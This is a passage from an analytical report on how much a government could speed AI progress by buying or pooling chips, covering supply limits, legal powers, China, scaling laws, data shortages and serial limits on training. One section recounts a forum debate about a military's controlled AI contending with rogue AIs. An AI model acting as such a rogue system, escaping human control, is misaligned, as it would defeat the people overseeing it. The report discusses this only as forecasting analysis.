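Suppose the government gave OpenAI, the largest lab, an extra $244 billion in 2026. At Berg and Ho's prices, adjusted for their 30% yearly improvement, that would buy about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would already have about seven million by the end of the year if it quadrupled its fleet again. The money would raise its compute by about 80%, putting it five months ahead of its own growth trend.

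This also assumes that Nvidia and its suppliers could deliver 5.6 million more chips than they would have otherwise, which they probably could not. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that three companies make, and an advanced packaging step that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that year, so a state could not get much more by diverting supplies from phones or cars and would have to take them from other AI companies.

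If supply could not grow and companies kept their budgets unchanged, adding $244 billion to the roughly $1 trillion spent on AI worldwide would raise prices by about a quarter. The government would get about a fifth of the new chips, leaving fewer for everyone else. Prices rose similarly in 2026, when heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped push up the hourly price of using an AI chip by about 30%. The government could still concentrate hardware in one project by outbidding companies, but this would be expensive and would slow down the labs that lost chips.

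A government could increase the supply of memory and chips by promising to buy them for years ahead, much as Operation Warp Speed promised to buy vaccines, so that manufacturers would build more factories. But factories take years to build, so this would do little for a program meant to produce results in two years. Companies sometimes can't spend even the money they already have. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity.

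State money would matter more if private growth slowed, and there are reasons to expect that it will. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but they can't keep doing so once they have most of the chips. After that, Epoch AI calculates, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in run size since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this trend might end around 2027.

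Private money has not run out so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and was quadrupling that spending each year. But if the leading labs' growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, the same state action would save about 50% more time, as the table shows.

| Action by the state | Compute multiplied by | Months saved at 2.5× yearly growth | At 4× | At 5× |
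|---|---|---|---|---|
| $244 billion of extra hardware for the largest lab | 1.8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Pooling the five labs' chips | 3.5 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Pooling nearly all AI chips in the United States | 6.6 | 25 | 16 | 14 |
| Tenfold increase | 10 | 30 | 20 | 17 |

### Priority orders, land and seizure

A government can also have its orders filled first, a priority that companies can't easily buy. The main American tool for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains the act's two most used parts. Title I lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before others. Title III lets the government pay for new production through purchases, promises to purchase and other financial support.

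Title I of the Defense Production Act could put a national project ahead of every other customer of Nvidia, which is an American company. But it does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most complex machines those factories use. A priority order also doesn't increase the number of chips made, so other customers, mostly AI companies, would have to wait longer for theirs.

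The Act may be more useful for electricity, where AI developers compete with many other customers. Utility Dive reports that forecasters expect American summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, with much of the increase coming from data centers. Transformers and other grid equipment take a long time to arrive. A priority order that got a site its transformers six months early would make other customers wait longer for theirs, but the gain for the site would be considerable, since the size of the largest site nearly doubles in that time.

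The Trump administration began to use these powers for energy in 2026. In March an executive order gave the Energy Department authority over priority contracts for energy. In April the president issued determinations under Title III covering gas, coal, petroleum, the grid and large energy projects, and in one of them he called the country's capacity to produce grid equipment "dangerously limited" (Federal Register 2026). In August the department approved an order on how its staff and contractors should handle priority ratings.

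So far this is mostly a legal framework. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the April determinations do not directly require companies to do anything, and the construction magazine ENR found no projects, funding or timelines in them. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, almost 100 times what Congress provided for 2026. The Energy Department can also lend up to $200 billion through 2028, with priority for projects that raise energy supply, according to S&P Global. If those loans speed up power plants for private data centers, they will shorten the companies' timelines as well as the state's.

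A government can also offer federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including the Manhattan Project's old site at Oak Ridge. The government can waive or speed up its own permits there, and local zoning rules have much less force. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months, whereas 16 months for a similar project would normally count as very impressive. A government would have to build quickly just to match that private company's record.

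Pooling the companies' chips, which saves the most time in these estimates, depends more on legal power than on money. Berg and Ho write that the Defense Production Act lets the government requisition power plants, but the original Act's powers to requisition property were in Title II, which lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Title I of the Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and a government might argue that this includes time on a company's machines. The companies would probably fight that in court unless they had agreed to it, and every month in court would reduce the time saved.

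### Voters and Taiwan

Local opposition could slow both private and public construction, for example if voters reject data centers in local ballots. Such votes would make a national program less popular, and a site on federal land, such as Oak Ridge, would still need power lines and water from the surrounding region. But if local bans slow companies down, federal land becomes more valuable, because building there would save more time compared with private construction.

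A war over Taiwan would have a similar effect on a much larger scale. Berg and Ho point out that a national project might start during such a war, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to supply all the chips. The United States would have to work mainly with the machines it already had. A project that pooled them might reach a given level of compute much sooner than companies that could no longer buy more, but both would get there later than in peacetime.

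### China

China has much less to pool. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million, so if the Chinese government had seized every AI chip in the country, it would have had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI alone.

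A larger budget would not change this quickly. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, lacks high-bandwidth memory, and American and allied export controls restrict what it can buy. One of its data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

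American export policy could therefore matter more to a Chinese program than how much Beijing spends. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

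## What more compute buys, and where data runs short

A larger training run is worth having only if it produces a more capable model. Developers use scaling laws to predict what they will get, and the best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. They trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results:

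loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 / *D*⁰·²⁸

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text.

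Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP. If a developer increases *N* and *D* in the best proportion, the formula implies that the reducible loss (the part above the floor) is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, and 500 times cuts it by about 60%. Pooling the chips of the five leading American labs would give the largest lab 3.5 times its own compute, which would cut the reducible loss by about 17%.

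The DeepMind team tested the idea by building a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as the lab's earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better with the same compute. Twenty tokens per parameter then became the usual rule of thumb.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the study's data from its charts and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. The formula also contradicted the rule of thumb, because its exponents imply that tokens per parameter should rise as runs get larger. The Epoch team's corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. It gives slightly larger gains from compute, with ten times as much cutting the reducible loss by 34% and 500 times as much cutting it by 67%. But both formulas are extrapolations at the scale of a national project.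 Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Berg and Ho imagined would be more than 300,000 times larger.

### Loss and ability

Nobody can say in advance what a model with 60% less reducible loss could do. The best evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He called the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of the training data.

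GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a recent model had losses of about 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). This means they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-unsolved mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single chat thread, even though the improvements in loss look small. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

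Models can also become much more capable while their loss stays almost the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

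Kaplan concludes that loss gives a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum. So a state that did a giant pretraining run would probably get a stronger starting point, but much of the model's final ability would depend on what it did after pretraining.

### How much text a giant run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times the usable stock of public human text, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate already allows for training on good text several times.

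By the same arithmetic, 300 trillion tokens of text can support a run of at most about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the national run. This limit is very uncertain because it rises with the square of the number of tokens. At the low end of the token estimate, it is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which companies' largest runs may have passed by the end of 2026. At the high end, it is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is enough for the national run.

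Developers also train leading models on much more text than the rule of thumb suggests, up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning. At that ratio, the national run would need about 8,000 trillion tokens. A state that wanted one very capable model and did not mind the cost of running it could stay closer to 20 tokens per parameter.

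If the project ran short of text, it could still spend the extra compute on a larger model. How much the shortage would reduce the benefit depends on which version of the formula is right. Suppose the project had 300 trillion tokens and increased its compute from 2.7 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under the 2022 formula, the reducible loss would fall by 13%, compared with 26% if there were enough text. Under Epoch AI's correction, it would fall by 27% instead of 30%, so the shortage would hardly matter. More text reduces the error faster in the corrected version, so model size matters more at this scale.

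### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but the benefit faded after that. Patel and Han cite more recent work showing that a small, carefully filtered collection repeated dozens of times gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition, so repetition cannot fill the rest of the gap.

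Choosing and cleaning text has helped more than improving model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the recipes and collections, then compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

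These were tiny runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over fully to larger ones. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, while large models can probably cope with a lot of poor text. Patel and Han also think the main achievement of the design work was to make large runs possible. Training tends to break down as models and clusters grow, and many innovations fixed such failures.

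Developers can also have a model write new text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training more than 1,000 models. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with the original pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster, and training only on synthetic text in the style of textbooks did worse. So synthetic text seems to work as a supplement. If it made up a third of the mixture, it would stretch 300 trillion tokens to 450 trillion, still far short of 800 trillion. The AI labs use synthetic data widely but publish little about it. Patel and Han did not test it, and they warn that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data adds little.

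### Checkable tasks and government files

Reinforcement learning depends much less on the supply of text. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times while another program checks the answers, so the developer uses compute to produce training material. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. For a state that has plenty of machines but is short of text, reinforcement learning would be an obvious way to use them.

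The gains are largest where developers have built suitable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that after reasoning models appeared, progress was faster on every measure it used except an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. More compute would let a state run many more attempts, but the state would still need problems worth solving and a reliable way to check the answers, both of which companies are already working on.

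A government has its own text, but probably not enough to matter for pretraining. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages of paper records. At about 500 tokens a page, they contain around 7 trillion tokens, less than 1% of what the giant run needs, and someone would have to scan most of them. Nobody outside the government knows how much classified text exists. Training on it could make a model better at military and intelligence work, but there is no obvious reason to expect gains in mathematics or programming.

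Private email and messages are a far larger source of training data. A state might try to force companies to hand them over, which would start a legal fight. The companies could also train on them first, if the law and their customers allowed it.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models at the end of pretraining in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. Under either version of the Chinchilla formula, steady growth in compute would instead make the loss fall by slightly less each year.

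Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute or its methods improved. We can't tell which from the published chart because it shows dates rather than FLOP, as Raschka notes with regret. Knowing the loss floor would help, but nobody knows it for OpenAI's code. If the 2022 exponents held, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about six times the compute with a floor of 0.3, but about 60 times with a floor of 0.6.

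A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the cause may be that OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute almost at once. If compute would normally have grown four- or fivefold a year, two missed years come to a factor of 16 to 25, which is within the range above. METR's plot would then show OpenAI catching up, with no permanent change in speed. It would also show that a company can have machines long before it knows how to use them for a larger run. A state that suddenly acquired ten times as many machines could face the same delay.

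Some of the fall may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The sample of code is small, and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may affect comparisons with older models.

So far, the sevenfold faster fall in loss has not brought a matching speedup in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, shows no comparable break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

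### What better methods do to a lead in compute

Anthropic has given clearer evidence that methods matter. According to Faisal, it has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a quarter of what xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, could have carried out about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, enough for runs 40 times larger. The company evidently had better uses for the machines, such as experiments and serving customers.

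Better methods also reduce the time that a state saves by buying hardware. Each year's improvements let companies do *a* times as much with the same compute, so *a* joins their yearly compute growth *g* in the earlier formula for a state that multiplies its compute by *m*:

time saved = log *m* / log (*g* × *a*)

Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, pooling the five labs' chips would put the project about seven months ahead in effective compute, compared with 11 months if methods stood still. A tenfold increase in compute would put it 14 months ahead instead of 20. If methods improved fourfold a year, these leads would shrink to about five and ten months. The value of *a* for the largest models is unknown, and it may rise as AI does more of the work of finding better methods.

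Still, hardware and methods help each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that do little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A state with the largest machines would benefit most from such ideas and could test them in runs large enough to show their value. A small laboratory might reasonably abandon the same idea after seeing little gain.

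### The argument over brute force

In a LessWrong exchange about whether hardware can make up for weaker ideas, a commenter imagined a military running a fairly simple AI that people understood and controlled, against rogue AIs with far less hardware. He assumed that clever designs bring diminishing returns, so a rival with a better design could not be much more intelligent if it had millions of times less compute. As evidence, he pointed out that changes to the design of language models have mattered less than model size and data, and that quite different designs show similar abilities.

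The reply was that this evidence comes from one family of methods. Trying many small changes within that family reveals little about a fundamentally different approach. The human brain seems to learn from much less data than language models do. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on huge numbers of sums and still could not add reliably, although addition is simple enough that an ideal learner would consider the right rule after a couple of examples. If data is the limit, a rival whose models learn more from each example, or who knows how to make good synthetic data, could win with much less hardware.

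The 2022 formula partly supports this reply. With 300 trillion tokens, even unlimited compute would not reduce the third term, which is the error from too little text, and the loss would be about the same as that of the national run with enough text. A rival that learned twice as much from each token would cut that term by 18%, which no number of chips could do. In the corrected formula this error is smaller, so adding compute could lower the loss further.

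The first commenter then said that most possible connections in the brain are missing, in an irregular pattern that current chips cannot exploit. He expected future chips to handle such patterns and run AI about 100 times faster. A military could use its own AI to find new designs and build chips to suit them, while a rogue system would be limited to existing chips. His opponent answered that existing chips can already run a vast range of programs, and that an AI able to do software research quickly would adapt its methods to those chips. He added that if AIs improve themselves, a small early lead can grow, so the military would also have to start early enough.

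The case for brute force depends mostly on the assumption that the state has a million times as much compute as its rival. The 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's project would give it that advantage over a small university laboratory with 27. The case is strong against such a rival but weak against the AI companies. Pooling nearly all the AI chips in the United States would have given a state 6.6 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and Patel and Han measured a larger gain than that from better text alone. If the state took over the companies, it would also get their researchers and methods, and its remaining rivals would be laboratories abroad or somebody with a new idea.

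### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks such an idea exists and that nobody has found it yet. In his view, intelligence has a fairly simple core that large language models lack, and developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as figuring things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

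Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its folded outer layer, as a roughly uniform learning system that begins with random connections. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet humans have used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. No present theory of the cortex is good enough to build a working copy, so he thinks at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

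Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that a human-level AI of this kind would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. That is a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Once such a system did anything impressive, he expects superintelligence would take up to 30 more person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

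Byrnes argues that such a valuable method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden discoveries of this kind are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but he gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite its fame and a million-dollar prize, but which might still have had an elegant proof. AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

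That proof makes two other objections Byrnes discusses stronger than they were in 2025. One is that language models will reach superintelligence before any new method is ready. The other is that they will discover the new method themselves, which would make it part of the progress already under way. Byrnes expected language models to be useful tools for researchers, in the same class as software libraries, but systems that solve famous open problems are plainly more than that. The proof does not refute him, since his standard for AGI is a system that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. His estimate of the compute is much harder to defend. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that an existing chip could do the same work, and his figure rests on a contested reading of neuroscience.

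If Byrnes is right, buying data centers would do almost nothing to bring the discovery forward. He thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. A state could pay for more of them, but it wouldn't know which line of work to support. Levin and Maas would call this a problem with a small surface area. The hardware would become useful only after the discovery, when each chip might run a human-level mind. By then, Byrnes expects, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one, and the companies would also have millions of chips ready to run it.

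## Which parts of training cannot be hurried

Hardware shortens only the work that a project can divide among machines. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and *r* times as many machines share the rest, then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *r*)

If 10% of a job is serial, 10 times as many machines will finish it 5.3 times as fast, 100 times as many will finish it 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 times as many will finish it 9.9 times as fast. No amount of hardware can speed the job up more than tenfold, because the serial part still takes the same time. The earlier formula for a ten-year project expresses the same law in years, and this example corresponds to a project with one serial year.

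Once companies have given that project ten times as many machines, more than half of the remaining time goes to steps that must run one after another. Extra hardware doesn't shorten those steps, so a state that adds more after that can't double the speed.

### Updates, batches and test runs

A training run is a sequence of steps. In each step, the machines run the model on a batch of examples, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly. Many machines can share the examples in one batch, but the steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameters produced by the step before it.

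Berg and Ho imagine a cluster of 27 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization the cluster could do the arithmetic for GPT-4's training run in about half an hour. But if the run took 100,000 updates, and each update took at least one second, it would last at least about 28 hours, however many chips it used.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates, up to a point. One batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. Averaging over more examples improves the estimate, but once it is good, further examples mostly confirm it. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a simple formula described this fairly well:

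updates = *M* × (1 + *C* / *B*)

*B* is the batch size and *M* is the smallest number of updates that could reach a given loss. *C* is the critical batch size, at which training takes 2*M* updates.

How much pooling chips would shorten a training run depends heavily on the batch size the company already uses. Suppose a company trains at the critical batch size and its run takes 100 days. Pooling the five leading labs' chips would give it 3.5 times the machines, and a batch 3.5 times as large would cut the run to 64 days. Unlimited machines would cut it to 50. If the company had been using only a tenth of the critical batch size, the pooled machines would cut the 100-day run to 35 days.

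The critical batch size also depends on what the model is learning. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes asked how long it would take to train an AI that learned as a brain does. A commenter replied that larger batches are useful for harder and more varied tasks. A future AI learning from text, video and thousands of games at once might be able to use almost any amount of hardware. The commenter cited a 2021 image-recognition experiment in which training took 117,000 updates with small batches, but only 3,000 when every update used the whole collection of images. With enough machines, the second method could finish 39 times faster, though it requires more computation in total.

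A state would probably rather train a larger model than finish the same one sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 500 times the compute uses 22 times as much text. Unless the batch can also grow 22-fold, the larger run needs more updates in a row and takes longer, even on a cluster 500 times as fast.

Before a large training run, developers test settings and designs on small models. Byrnes believed that OpenAI had trained the full GPT-3 only once, with every setting extrapolated from smaller runs. He guessed that a new kind of AI might need only one or two full-length runs, since developers can often fix a run that goes wrong instead of starting again. Developers can do the small runs at the same time, but they use what they learn from one round to decide what to try in the next.

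Extra machines can replace some of these rounds, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose a team runs five three-week rounds, testing ten options in each and keeping the best. That takes 50 runs and 15 weeks. To do everything in a single round, the team would have to test every combination of options, which takes 100,000 runs. With ten times the machines, it could run 100 tests at once and merge the rounds in pairs, finishing in nine weeks instead of 15. However, some results appear only in models too large to test this freely. If OpenAI did spend two years failing to make larger pretraining runs work, its small tests evidently had not prepared it for the large ones.

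### A childhood's worth of arithmetic

Goertzel's plan raises the same problem in a simpler form. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, he imagined a robot or virtual character that could build something surprising out of blocks when asked. People would then teach it. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one reader asked why an AI should need more than five minutes to take in enough experience to reach an adult level.

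A rough calculation gives the computing speed needed to fit a human upbringing into five minutes. A person needs about 0.2 billion seconds of interacting with the world, or six years and four months without a break, to reach a nearly adult level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, so growing up takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing that many in five minutes would take a machine running at nearly 10²² operations per second. The fastest machines at the time of the calculation managed about 10¹⁵.

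If one of those operations equals one FLOP, 27 million H100s at 40% utilization would do the calculation in about three minutes. Other estimates of the brain's computing speed are much higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a skeptical forecast, gives the highest used here, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. The table gives the time for each estimate, with OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 for comparison.

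| Brain's speed, FLOP per second | Total FLOP for 0.2 billion seconds | Time on 27 million H100s | Time on OpenAI's 1.74 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 weeks | 11 months |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 months | 9 years |

The national cluster would save 45 minutes if Kurzweil was right, but more than eight years if the highest estimate is right, which would make hardware well worth buying. These figures cover only arithmetic and assume that the machines can keep all the chips busy on a single childhood.

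These figures also depend on the experience arriving as fast as the chips can process it. The commenter who calculated them doubted that it would, because an AI might have to try something, see how people responded and correct itself, as a child does. At first its only intelligent partners would be humans, who are slow, but it could learn faster once there were other adult-level AIs to talk to. If it learned at human speed, a single AI would need the full six years and four months, whichever brain estimate is used. Waiting for people or for events in the world may therefore limit training long before computing speed does.

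### Learning from consequences

Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, accounted for this kind of delay in their forecast. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs. They got that figure by multiplying ten probabilities, including a 40% chance that somebody would find a way for AI to learn faster than people do.

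Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost everything important by acting, seeing what happens and acting again. A child strapped to a chair and shown films could not later walk away and go to college. Computers can learn more from each result, but they can't make the result arrive sooner. An AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving the recipe after each, takes as long as a human chef. A hundred kitchens could bake them all at once, but they would all use the same untested recipe.

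In their account, copying still helps a great deal. Once an AI has the equivalent of a chemistry degree, its owners can train copies in every branch of chemistry at the same time. The delay is therefore the length of one education rather than all of them combined, but that is still 20 or 30 years for the most skilled work. If the necessary methods and hardware arrived just before 2043, AI chemists and lawyers would appear around 2073.

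They suggest three ways around this: realistic simulations of each job, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many robots that act in parallel and update one shared model. They doubt that any of these would work across the whole economy in time. In games, systems that learned by playing have beaten those that learned only from the largest and best collections of recorded games.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he saw no reason to treat serial learning time as a serious obstacle over 20 years. He argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and that an experienced person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours. An AI could likewise carry over what it had learned from simulations, recordings and shorter tasks.

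Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system, and Christiano thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies learning in parallel would cut the serial time at least tenfold, which would reduce 30 years to three. Based on existing reinforcement learning, he estimated that a system needs about 10,000 attempts in succession, with huge numbers of others running in parallel. If each attempt takes an hour, the series lasts 417 days. He considered this figure cautious because few physical tasks take a whole hour to give useful feedback.

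He thought AI could learn to do research quickly even without parallel learning. People become capable researchers after about 20 years of experience. An AI running at ten times human speed would need two years if its surroundings kept up, and he expected that most of the settings in which people develop hardware and software could also run at least ten times faster. Such an AI could then help with the slower physical skills.

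### Whether copies can pool what they learn

The tenfold saving is Christiano's judgment, not a measurement, and it assumes that many copies can combine their experience. Byrnes turned this assumption into a thought experiment in which a developer makes ten copies of a model with roughly the mind of an eight-year-old. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking program or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether the developer could then merge the copies into one model that knew everything they had learned as well as if it had done all ten activities in turn.

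Byrnes expected machine learning engineers to say that copies of an AI could learn different subjects separately and then merge what they learned, since engineers do something similar every day. He expected biologists to disagree, since brains have never done it. He placed himself in between, because some lessons have to come in order. People learn multiplication before exponents, and both before advanced algebra. But he was cautiously optimistic that the copies could gain 30 years of experience in less than 30 years if their subjects were different enough and they merged and separated often enough.

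The commenter on batch sizes thought even this conceded too much to the biologists. Animals can't split and merge, so their brains are no evidence about whether a learning method could benefit from doing so. The commenter gave the example of a person facing a maze full of traps, who would gain from watching many others run through it first. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but did not know whether it could cut 30 years to 15, five, or two. Another commenter pointed out that the brain somehow learns quickly from one experience at a time, without averaging over a batch. An AI with that ability would depend less on copies.

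Byrnes also considered the worst case for hardware, in which an AI could reach human level only by controlling a real robot for tens of thousands of consecutive hours. At 30,000 hours, that would take almost three and a half years even with infinitely fast computers. He thought this scenario highly unlikely. People who have spent their lives in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, so he expected that an AI could likewise learn first from videos, books and simulations, then finish with a little physical practice.

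### How long reinforcement learning takes

A 2025 *Nature* paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives one of the fullest published accounts of a reinforcement learning run. The run trained R1-Zero, one of the company's R1 models, on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. It took about 198 hours on 512 chips and updated the model 10,400 times, or once every 69 seconds on average. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

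The number of updates is close to Christiano's 10,000. But the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek made 16 updates from each set, so the cycle of acting and learning from the results happened only about 650 times, taking about 18 minutes each time. This supports Christiano's view that developers can replace a long series of lessons with a much shorter series of large ones, at least where a computer can check the answers. American labs publish little about the length of their runs, but their current ones are almost certainly larger.

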